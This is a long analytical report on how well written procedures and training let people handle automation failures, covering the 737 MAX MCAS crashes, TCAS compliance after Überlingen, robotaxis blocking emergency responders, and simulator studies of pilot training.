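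### Could a better-trained crew have recovered?

Many pilots think the crew of Lion Air 610 could have handled the failure with the existing procedure. Code7700's *Lion Air 610*, a case study on a website for pilots, describes the flight as apparently a simple case of runaway trim. The crew of Lion Air 43 used the existing procedure and landed, which supports this view, as does the Lion Air 610 crew's weak performance in earlier training.

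The NTSB made a similar argument about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022 and blamed repeated MCAS commands caused by a bad sensor reading. NTSB (2022) then took the unusual step of publishing comments that the Ethiopian authorities had left out of the report. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures and that the airline had not prepared its pilots well enough. It also thought a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane, while the Ethiopians blamed a fault in the aircraft.

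National interests may have affected both positions, since Ethiopia's government owned the airline and the United States is home to the manufacturer. But Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* also criticised the Ethiopian report for neglecting the crew's performance. Investigators need to examine what the pilots did to explain why one crew lands and another crashes.

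The main reply is that Boeing had to design the MAX for the crews who would fly it. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said in 2019 that neither crew reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. Neither captain was a beginner. According to the House report, the Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and his first officer more than 4,200, though the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, tried the scenario in a simulator and told Congress that even though he knew what was coming, he could see how crews would run out of time.

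Boeing's choices also weaken its case for blaming training. It left the system out of the manual, so it could not reasonably expect airlines to practise for it, and it discouraged Lion Air from using a simulator.

Better-trained crews would probably have saved at least one of the aircraft, but the fault would have remained, and a crew would have had to work out the same problem each time a sensor failed. Early commentary blamed the dead pilots, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone, although official investigators and congressional staff soon shifted much of the blame to Boeing and the FAA.

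In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to make Boeing reassess the MAX in light of every alert a failure would produce, to require the same of other airliner makers, and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also asked for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit displays that show which of several alerts a crew should deal with first. The NTSB pointed out that the problem was older than the MAX. In 2009, the crew of Air France 447 received a string of failure messages that did not lead them to the cause, blocked speed sensors.

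A month later, an international panel of regulators invited by the FAA to examine the certification published its report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The report found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system during certification, because the information was scattered across many documents. That helps explain how the FAA could approve thinner manuals without knowing how strong MCAS had become.

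### What changed before the MAX flew again

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to return to service in November 2020. The FAA's review (FAA, 2021) is organised around seven safety issues. The table shows how the agency and Boeing dealt with each.

| Safety issue | Remedy | What had to change |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | It compares both, and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Aircraft |
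| MCAS activated repeatedly | It activates once each time the angle becomes too high | Aircraft |
| MCAS could overpower the pilot | The pilot can always hold the nose up with the column | Aircraft |
| Crews did not respond as expected | Eight rewritten or new emergency checklists, and simulator sessions for every MAX pilot | Checklists and training |
| The sensor-disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft | Working alert on all of them | Aircraft |
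| Other faults could also move the stabiliser | The two flight computers check each other | Aircraft |
| A bad sensor could pass unnoticed after maintenance | A sensor test and a test flight for each aircraft before return | Airline maintenance |

Most of the fix was redesign, and the first three changes would have prevented both accidents without any action by the crew. Boeing had promised those changes when the Indonesian report came out in 2019. Simulator training covers the cases the software does not. All MAX pilots had to practise stopping a runaway stabiliser, trimming by hand and flying with a false sensor reading. Boeing itself recommended simulator training in January 2020, after years of marketing the aircraft as needing none.

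The overload of alerts took longer to address. If a sensor fails now, MCAS stays off, but the stick shaker can still activate for the rest of the flight. European regulators agreed to let pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. Congress required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for crews to shut off false stall warnings, including on aircraft already in service, in return for lifting its crew-alerting deadline. Until airlines install these, pilots still have to adapt to a known problem with false warnings.

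### Überlingen and the question of whom to obey

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) involves a much simpler procedure. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and first warns the crew of traffic. If a collision looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed command such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate their commands so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The software calculates each manoeuvre on the assumption that the crew will begin to respond after five seconds (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

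On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the German accident report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), both crews heard the first traffic warning 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. After another seven seconds, TCAS commanded the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend.

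The Boeing's pilots descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev kept descending. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller was working alone that night because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He noticed the conflict too late and could not see the TCAS commands. The Boeing crew reported their TCAS descent only 13 seconds before the collision.

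The Tupolev crew had no clear rule to follow. Investigators found that instructions from the international civil aviation body ICAO, national authorities, airlines and the TCAS manufacturer were incomplete and partly contradictory. Some described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, so a pilot could reasonably conclude that the controller's instructions took priority. A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 had already shown the danger. One of the two Japan Airlines crews also followed the controller instead of TCAS, and a violent last-moment manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

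In November 2003, ICAO changed its rules to require crews to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. This was a very good procedure because it settled the one question that had divided the Tupolev's pilots, applied everywhere, and took very little to implement.

### How often pilots follow the rule

Unlike the MAX investigators, researchers studying TCAS could look at ordinary flights as well as crashes, because aircraft transmit each advisory to radar stations on the ground.

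In *What's Going On Up There?* (2020), Drozdowski and Michalski of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, used a year of such data from central and western Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,373 advisories, or one for every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

The first advisory to each aircraft counted as followed if the aircraft had reached the required rate of climb or descent.

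| Response to the first advisory | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

The eight-second test was too strict. ICAO expects a pilot to take five seconds to react and then accelerate gently, at a quarter of the force of gravity. From level flight, reaching a descent of 1,500 feet per minute at that rate takes 3.1 seconds, for a total of

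5 + 3.1 = 8.1 seconds.

A pilot who did exactly what ICAO expects would narrowly fail, and one who had been climbing would fail by more. But delays in the radar data could give a crew up to three extra seconds. The tracking software also estimates vertical speed imperfectly.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs*, removed duplicates, re-examined 1,176 resolution advisories, and added a second method that credits pilots for doing as much as the aircraft could in the time available. They still concluded that crews had failed to follow a substantial number of advisories correctly, and that only about a third of responses were correct in the worst categories. Airline crews generally did better than cargo, business and military crews, but the type of aircraft made no significant difference. These results are less damning than the 38% figure suggests,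 but the crews were trained professionals responding to a spoken command that overrides every other instruction.

One explanation is that many advisories look unnecessary. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS issues many nuisance alerts, particularly near busy airports where pilots are keeping apart by eye. Two-thirds of the European advisories were instructions to level off, which often go to crews climbing or descending quickly towards a height that would have kept them safely apart from the other aircraft. A crew that can see the traffic, or knows its assigned height, may well think its own judgement is more reliable than the software.

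Training is also uneven. According to the *TCAS RA Survey*, a study of European pilots, airlines train pilots on the less common and more demanding commands only about 30% of the time. Among pilots involved in an advisory that a crew did not follow, about 5% said they had received no TCAS training in the previous five years.

Mid-air collisions have nevertheless become extremely rare. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet transport aircraft at about one per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. At today's traffic that is roughly one every nine years. Better radar and air traffic control contributed to the decline along with TCAS, and most advisories do not involve aircraft that would have collided. So poor compliance removes a safety margin that crews seldom need. In the European data, aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance when crews followed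 the advisory than when they did not, which suggests that the rule works when crews follow it.

TCAS also has gaps that remain even when pilots follow its every command. In January 2025 an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew received a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision, but no command to climb or descend, because TCAS does not issue such commands that close to the ground.

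### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

Engineers also changed TCAS after Überlingen. The version now required in Europe is better at reversing its commands when one aircraft does the opposite of what it should. It also replaces the instruction "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots answered by climbing or descending faster, with "level off". Even so, aircraft were moving in the wrong direction eight seconds after about 40% of the level-off advisories in the 2020 study.

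Airbus went further and connected TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on when an advisory arrives, the autopilot flies the required climb or descent while the pilots watch. If it is off, the display shows the pilot how far to pitch the nose. Airbus introduced the function on the A380 and later offered it on other models. It cites the Eurocontrol finding that crews fail to follow more than 40% of advisories correctly. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, has studied extending automatic responses to all aircraft with TCAS. According to IFATCA, international pilots' and controllers' associations advise crews to leave the autopilot connected if it can fly the advisory.

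*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports a Georgia Tech simulator study in which pilots complied fully with collision-avoidance instructions in 68% of runs. Automatic responses raised that share, but in one demanding case, a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, they greatly reduced the proportion of time the aircraft flew as it should. A training programme also improved compliance, but every pilot has to be retrained every few years for an event that most will meet only a handful of times in a career.

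ACAS X, the newer system designed to replace TCAS, uses commands computed from probabilities instead of fixed rules, partly to reduce unnecessary alerts. Katz and colleagues list uncertainty about how the pilot will respond among the things such a system has to handle. Allowing for that uncertainty is more realistic than assuming the pilot will respond within a fixed number of seconds, and it requires the system's maker to do more of the adapting.

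### How much a procedure can ask

Regulators were right to issue the MAX directive and the TCAS rule, which were both cheap, quick and correct. The directive required pilots to recognise a disguised fault among several alarms, pick the right checklist and complete its steps in order against heavy control forces. It failed within about four months. The TCAS rule only requires pilots to follow a spoken instruction, but a large share of crews still respond late, weakly or in the wrong direction.

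In both cases the more lasting remedy was to move the task from the pilots to a machine, which helps only if the maker has allowed for the machine being wrong. MCAS also responded automatically to a sensor, and it killed people because it acted repeatedly on one bad reading without the pilots' knowledge. Airbus's TCAS mode is easier to trust because crews have trained on it, can see what it is doing and can disconnect it.

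Airline pilots practice so much that their record is probably near the upper limit of what a written procedure can achieve. A police officer facing a stalled robotaxi has had far less preparation. Opening a door to stop the car is as simple as following a TCAS instruction, but getting it moving again starts with a phone call and is closer in complexity to the 737 MAX checklist.

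## Incident records from driverless cars at emergency scenes

When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, the company keeps the car's video and logs, and usually no public agency investigates, whereas after an airliner crash investigators can recover the recorders and publish what they find. The public record of robotaxi incidents consists of fire crews' memos, school-bus cameras, passengers' phone videos, testimony at city hearings and a few recall reports. These sources can establish that something went wrong, and often how it happened. They are a poor guide to how common such incidents are, because a case enters the record only if somebody notices and reports it.

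### San Francisco in 2022 and 2023

San Francisco's agencies kept the first large record. Waymo and General Motors' Cruise were running driverless cars there at the time. Fire department memos from 2022 and 2023 describe at least 68 cases of the cars obstructing crews. The city also collected reports of almost 600 unexpected stops, which officials believed were a fraction of the total. In April 2022, a fire engine pulled into the opposite lane to pass a parked garbage truck and met a Cruise car that did not back up, so the garbage collector had to run out and move the truck. In January 2023, firefighters broke a Cruise car's window to stop it at a fire scene.

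These complaints had little effect on the state's decisions. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, voted three to one to let both companies charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Four days later, a pedestrian died after being hit by a vehicle. The fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed the ambulance and contributed to the poor outcome. Cruise replied that one of its cars had soon left and that the ambulance had a clear path past the other, and the two sides never agreed. Even with video, it is hard to tell how a short delay affected a badly injured patient, so a death that a stalled car helped to cause could easily be recorded as an ordinary road death.

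On 17 August, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was responding to a call, and the DMV almost immediately had the company halve its fleet. In October it suspended Cruise's permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Regulators responded quickly to crashes but slowly or not at all when cars blocked emergency crews.

After the fire-engine collision, Cruise said its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in San Francisco in the first seven months of 2023, a figure that companies rarely publish. The 68 memos amount to about one for every 2,500 of those encounters, but this isn't a reliable failure rate because the memos cover both companies and a longer period, and Cruise may have counted every time a car drove past a parked ambulance.

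### Cars that stop and wait for help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, according to LexisNexis' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on, and the company suspended service until the next day. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation came in a spike. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that nearly 1,600 cars froze for at least two minutes.

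Waymo's staffing figure for February 2026, about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide, gives a rough idea of the queue. If all 70 had worked only on San Francisco and every car had asked at once, each agent would have had

1,600 ÷ 70 ≈ 23 cars.

At two minutes per car, the last one would have waited about 46 minutes. The stops did not all happen at once, so most waits were probably shorter. Still, no realistic number of agents could have responded promptly if a large part of the fleet had sent help requests at the same time.

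Emergency officials could not get through to Waymo either. Carroll, the city's emergency management director, testified that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold, Futurism reported. California's 30-second limit for answering such calls did not take effect until July 2026. At four or more intersections, police had to call the company or a tow truck, or move the cars themselves. More than 60 Waymos needed moving in all, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. City supervisors took up Carroll's complaint that emergency crews had become Waymo's "roadside assistance".

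Waymo responded by updating its software so that cars would cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help during power cuts. This was better than only hiring more agents, who would have had nothing to do on an ordinary day. The update deals only with power cuts, though, and an earthquake could stop the cars for other reasons.

TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which emergency crews took control of Waymos and drove them out of traffic. In August 2025, a Waymo got stuck among stopped cars during a fire near Redwood City, south of San Francisco, and remote staff could not get it moving. A Waymo employee wanted officers at the scene to drive the car away and arrange transport for its passenger, even though the company has its own roadside team.

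### How many people stand behind the cars

About half of Waymo's 70 remote agents work in Arizona or Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Cruise told reporters in 2023 that it had one remote agent for every 15 to 20 cars, compared with Waymo's one for about 43. Waymo's cars might need less help, or its staff might be more thinly spread. At the same ratio, Waymo would have needed about 105 agents on duty for the 4,488 cars it recalled in November 2026.

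Staff on site can run into the same trouble as the cars. San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026 drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to restrict where riders could hail its cars, and had a team that could take manual control of stuck cars. The centre received reports of stalled Waymos more than two hours before the show. Several had run out of battery power, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic, so the cars blocked the road for two hours, The Star reported. Some drivers were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours.

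Waymo agreed that its cars had "contributed to congestion" but attributed the trouble to several factors. It had made most of the preparations a city might ask of a deployer. Keeping its cars out of the area entirely would have worked better, and a fireworks show is easy to anticipate.

### A minute at a mass shooting

After a mass shooting in Austin early on Sunday 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi picking up a passenger nearby blocked an ambulance heading to the scene. Waymo and ambulance officials confirmed that a bystander's video showed this, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). A police officer, in contact with Waymo, took nearly a minute to switch off the autonomous driving and move the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and police said there were no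 serious consequences.

This was close to the best result that Waymo's procedure can produce. Only one car was involved, the company answered, and an officer was free to drive. The procedure still took an officer away from a mass shooting for about a minute. In a narrower street the ambulance might have had to wait, and a minute could matter a great deal to someone bleeding heavily. A taxi driver who saw the ambulance could have pulled over in a few seconds.

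### Sleeping passengers and who should pay

The most frequent cases in the Austin record involve passengers who fall asleep in cars that have worked perfectly. When the car arrives, nobody is there to shake them awake. Remote staff speak through the car's speakers and watch through its cameras, and if they get no response, they often have to call 911. Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If the remote staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack.

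Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told TTNews that only about 3% of the 99 calls ended with a trip to hospital. Austin officials reported that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, although San Francisco would not give reporters a figure. San Francisco's agencies objected in early 2023 to 911 calls for passengers asleep in Cruise cars, according to Popular Science's *San Francisco is pushing back against the rise of robotaxis*, and cities were still sending crews to wake people up three years later.

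One proposed remedy is to bill the companies for responders' time. Many American cities already charge property owners for repeated false burglar alarms, and a sleeping passenger is a similar case. At Austin's rate of 11 calls a month, a hypothetical charge of $1,000 per call would raise

11 × 12 × $1,000 = $132,000 a year.

That would cover some of the city's costs, but it would be a small expense for a company that provides about 500,000 paid trips a week. It would pay for perhaps one extra employee to go out and knock on car windows.

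A charge for every call could also give remote staff a reason to wait another ten minutes before they dial, which could be harmful if three passengers in every 99 need a hospital. Charging for blocked roads but not for medical calls would be safer, as would waiving the charge when companies send their own staff at the same time. Texas cities would probably need a new state law to do either, because the state bars them from making their own rules for driverless vehicles.

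Waymo could fairly argue that its cars also save emergency crews work. It claims they have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, which would mean fewer ambulance calls, and a full account would subtract those calls from the burden the cars place on crews. But a company could both drive more safely and remove its cars faster, so the saving doesn't justify leaving one in front of a fire engine.

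### Cars that drive on

Remote staff can help only if the car sends a request. Koopman, the vehicle-safety researcher, told The Star that the cars often do not detect that they are in trouble and so never send one. More remote staff would not help in these cases, which may be the more dangerous ones.

In May 2026, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée entered a highway construction zone near San Mateo, California. By Slade's account, it swerved through the cones and accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane, passing a truck and workers, while highway patrol officers shouted at it to stop. He pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway on its own. Waymo later recalled the software and took its cars off freeways until late July.

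The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but the three cars entered the Burlingame closure three days later (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Unlike human drivers, these cars all run the same software, so when one mishandles a situation, the next can make the same mistake. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's closed-lane incidents.

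The sequence of events in the highway patrol's traffic break that same week is better documented, though the date is uncertain. Officers on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic so that a crew could clear debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars* that the Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car went back into line. So it was the police who adapted, and they did so in seconds because they were already in their cars.

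Potter dates the incident to Friday 6 November. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) places it on Tuesday 10 November, and Rivers puts it one day after the construction-zone entries, which is also the 10th. The date matters because Waymo also finished its update on obeying officers at intersections on 6 November. If the car met the traffic break on the 10th, it presumably had both updates and still tried to pass, though the update on officers may not have applied to a freeway. A video with more than three million views did not settle the date, but Waymo could do so from the car's log.

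Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such cases will keep appearing because driving is social as well as rule-based. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before meeting one in California, but stayed behind the police cars weaving ahead with their lights on. It is hard to list every situation in which a driver should do that.

### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and Austin's buses carry cameras that film those who don't. The school district's record is unusually good because it includes violations that no one complained about. The dispute is also a direct test of who adapts, since the district asked for one remedy and Waymo chose another.

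By 20 November 2025, the district had recorded 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses since the school year began in August. At least five came in November, after Waymo told the district about software updates. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road during the morning and afternoon hours when buses load and unload, until Waymo had fixed the fault. Waymo declined and relied on new software, which it finished installing on 17 November. It filed a recall in December.

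According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again before its lights went out or its stop arm folded back. The fault arose partly because Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.

The violations continued after the recall. In January 2026, a car in Austin sent a remote agent a query about whether a school bus ahead had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to a preliminary NTSB report. The agent made the mistake after the software had sensibly referred the question to a person. Working from a question on a screen and the view through the car's cameras, the agent was in a weaker position to judge than a driver looking at the bus.

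NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 after finding that most of the violations it knew of had happened after the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools counted 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had not received a school-bus citation since March.

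Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, which looks bad for the fix but doesn't prove that it did nothing. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the federal filing, reports that the agency withheld the total number of incidents, so a majority could mean 11 out of 20 or 90 out of 100. The fleet also grew quickly after the fix, so the cars met more buses. However, a lack of citations is weaker evidence that the fix worked than a lack of violations would be, because an officer has to issue a citation.

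The district's police pointed out that 98% of drivers who got one ticket for passing a stopped bus never got another, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing them. The comparison is a little unfair, because one driver encounters far fewer stopped buses than a fleet does. But a fleet that learns from every car's mistakes should have an advantage over separate drivers, and Waymo's took months to show one.

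The pause in Austin that the district proposed would have worked from the first day, but it would have cost Waymo some fares. Waymo instead kept the service running while it worked on a fix, which will protect children in every city if it eventually works. In the meantime, children crossing the road and bus drivers bore the risk, though they had no say in the choice. Waymo could have accepted the pause and still developed the fix.

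### Why nobody can compute a failure rate

Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate because they lack counts of both the failures and the occasions on which a failure could have happened. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not cases where a car blocks an ambulance without touching it. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, its summary listed only one report, a news item about a bus in Atlanta, and none from the manufacturer. The agency estimated at the time that the fleet had 2,000 cars.

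Companies don't publish how many emergency scenes their cars meet, so the other half of the calculation is also guesswork. Cruise's 168,000 encounters in seven months work out at 24,000 a month. If 300 cars were on the road, that is 80 per car per month. Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars in August 2026, so if they met emergency vehicles as often, they would have

4,000 × 80 × 12 = 3.84 million encounters a year.

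Many of those encounters would be trivial, such as passing an ambulance going the other way. The table combines different guesses about how many encounters matter with different guesses about how many failures happen.

| Assumptions | Failures a year | Encounters a year | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch's six cases are all there were, and every encounter counts | 6 | 3.84 million | 1 in 640,000 |
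| As many failures as cars that needed moving after the power cut; one encounter in 10 matters | 60 | 384,000 | 1 in 6,400 |
| Nine more failures for each of those 60; one encounter in 100 matters | 600 | 38,400 | 1 in 64 |

The highest rate is 10,000 times the lowest. The rate in the first row is certainly too low, since ten times as many cars were stranded in one evening in San Francisco as that rate implies. But we can't rule out the rate in the last row from the incident records, and it would be alarming for any vehicle at an emergency.

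Growing fleets make trends just as hard to interpret. In April 2026, WIRED reported that officials had complained to federal regulators that Waymo was backsliding. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* covered the same story, in which officials in Austin and San Francisco said the cars' behavior and the company's responses had improved and then worsened. Waymo, however, told The Star that unusual cases were becoming less frequent as it expanded.

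Both could be right, because the rate of incidents per car can fall while the total rises. Waymo had about 700 cars early in 2025 and nearly 4,000 in August 2026. In a hypothetical case where incidents rose from 10 to 30 a month over that time, the monthly rate would have fallen from about 14 to 7.5 per 1,000 cars. The company could truthfully report an improvement, but fire crews would meet three times as many stalled cars. The total matters more than the rate to a fire chief deciding how to staff a shift.

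The companies could narrow the range quickly, because their logs record when a car detected an emergency vehicle, how long it stood still, when staff answered and who finally moved it. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles should include some of this information, and they would be much more useful if they also recorded whether an emergency crew had been waiting.

### What more training could have changed

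Waymo trains crews in the cities where it operates, yet complaints continued in San Francisco and Austin, probably because most of the failures happened before a crew had anything to do.

| Incident | What held things up | Could better-trained crews have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Overloaded remote staff and hotline | A little; an officer still needed Waymo to release each car |
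| Austin shooting, March 2026 | Car in the ambulance's path | Perhaps by some seconds of the minute |
| San Francisco fireworks, July 2026 | Flat batteries and gridlock | No |
| Interstate 280, November 2026 | Car tried to pass patrol cars | No |
| School buses | Car drove on too soon | No |
| Sleeping passengers | Nobody in the car to wake them | No, though dispatchers could send fewer people |

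Police in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco reported similar problems to PERF, a research organisation for police chiefs. Cars struggled with irregular street closures, did not always respond properly to officers directing traffic, and sometimes blocked the road while picking up or dropping off passengers. Training officers would not fix any of these problems. It could help with the other complaint, that vehicles and procedures differ between companies, but responders would rather have less to learn. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, wants a single approach for all companies. He told TTNews that a firefighter on a four-minute response is not going to look up which vehicle and company they are dealing with.

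The record probably understates what training achieves. Nobody writes a memo or posts a video when a trained officer opens a door, phones the hotline and clears a car in 40 seconds, but people may well do both when an untrained officer spends ten minutes on the same car. Waymo has the time of every hotline call, so it could compare trained and untrained officers without waiting for a trial.

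## Controlled experiments on training pilots and clinicians

Officers who sign up for a course may already have been quicker than the rest, so hotline records alone cannot show what the training achieved. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to training and then exposing everyone to the same failure, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the training. Because researchers create the failure, they also know how many people faced it and how many coped.

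Experiments are less realistic than actual work. Pilots in a simulator know that nobody will die, and doctors reading a vignette (a short written case) know that a researcher chose it. Most of the experiments on pilots and clinicians also involved fewer than 100 people.

Training can have three different effects. A course may help a doctor get more out of a tool that works well, but this doesn't help when the tool fails. It may help the doctor notice that the tool is wrong. Practice in a simulator may help a pilot deal with an event that comes without warning.

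### Emergencies that pilots know are coming

Airlines have to train pilots for a set list of emergencies, and pilots usually know which ones a check will cover. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how well this training prepares pilots for unexpected emergencies. A press release on the work, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), mentions several recent crashes in which pilots did not apply skills they had learned in training.

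In the study, published in 2013, 18 airline pilots faced three events from the required list: a stall, in which the wings lose lift; a sudden change of wind close to the ground; and an engine failure on takeoff. Each pilot faced the events both as airlines present them in training and when there was no reason to expect them. The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied a great deal between pilots.

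The same pilots flew both versions, so they knew the manoeuvres. Casner and his colleagues concluded that the pilots had often practised the responses but had little practice in recognising an event and choosing a response. The experiment had no group with different training, so it did not test a way to close this gap. It also could not show how much worse the pilots would have done with no training.

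In the fatal 2009 crash of Colgan Air 3407 near Buffalo, the crew responded to an unexpected stall by wrongly pulling the nose up, overriding the system that was pushing it down. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, a recent simulator study, cites this accident as a reason to test trainees on events of differing urgency.

### Which flying skills survive the autopilot

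Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* which skills pilots keep when automation does most of the flying. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, each spent about five hours on the experiment. A copilot working for the researchers followed orders but never pointed out problems.

The pilots had kept their manual flying skills better than their mental skills. They mostly held course, speed and height when flying by hand, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows the pilot which control movements to make, turned off. Exceptions included the climb after an abandoned landing, when they strayed from the assigned speed in up to 38% of attempts, depending on how much automation they had.

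Navigation without the flight computer went much worse. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such a mistake.

The researchers then broke three instruments in turn, after secretly switching off the alerts that would normally report such a fault.

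| Failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind the true height | 16 of 16 | 69% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator showed the wrong direction | 94% | 63% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

So the pilots rarely struggled to notice the problem. All five who did not check a second altimeter then left their altitude. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. After the first warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

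Seven pilots reported that they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. This is discouraging for existing courses, but a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate benefit, and the practice was not randomly assigned. Casner and colleagues suspected that the airlines rehearsed only a few familiar failures.

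The researchers also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers think that pilots who stop following what the computer is doing lose the skills it has taken over. But less able pilots may also find it harder to follow the computer. The experiment could not show which explanation is right because it had no group of pilots who had flown for years without automation.

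Casner and colleagues followed up a 1971 experiment in which pilots learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. The pilots retained their control of the aircraft, but their mental arithmetic, sense of position and memory for procedures deteriorated considerably. The finding is relevant to anyone who must remember a sequence of steps they seldom use, such as an officer who takes a half-hour course on robotaxis in the spring and encounters one in the autumn.

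### Practice without a script

If predictable practice is the problem, airlines could make it less predictable. Researchers tried this in 2018 with 20 airline pilots in a simulator at Delft, in the Netherlands. The simulated aircraft was a light twin-propeller plane that was mostly unfamiliar to the pilots. The researchers divided the pilots mainly at random into two groups of ten, then moved a few to balance experience.

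Both groups practised handling the same two faults for about half an hour. An engine failed, or the rudder, which turns the nose left or right, stopped responding properly. One group heard beforehand which fault was coming and how to handle it, then repeated it several times. The other group knew only that something would go wrong. For them, the side, timing and wind changed from run to run, and the researchers explained the fault only after the first attempt.

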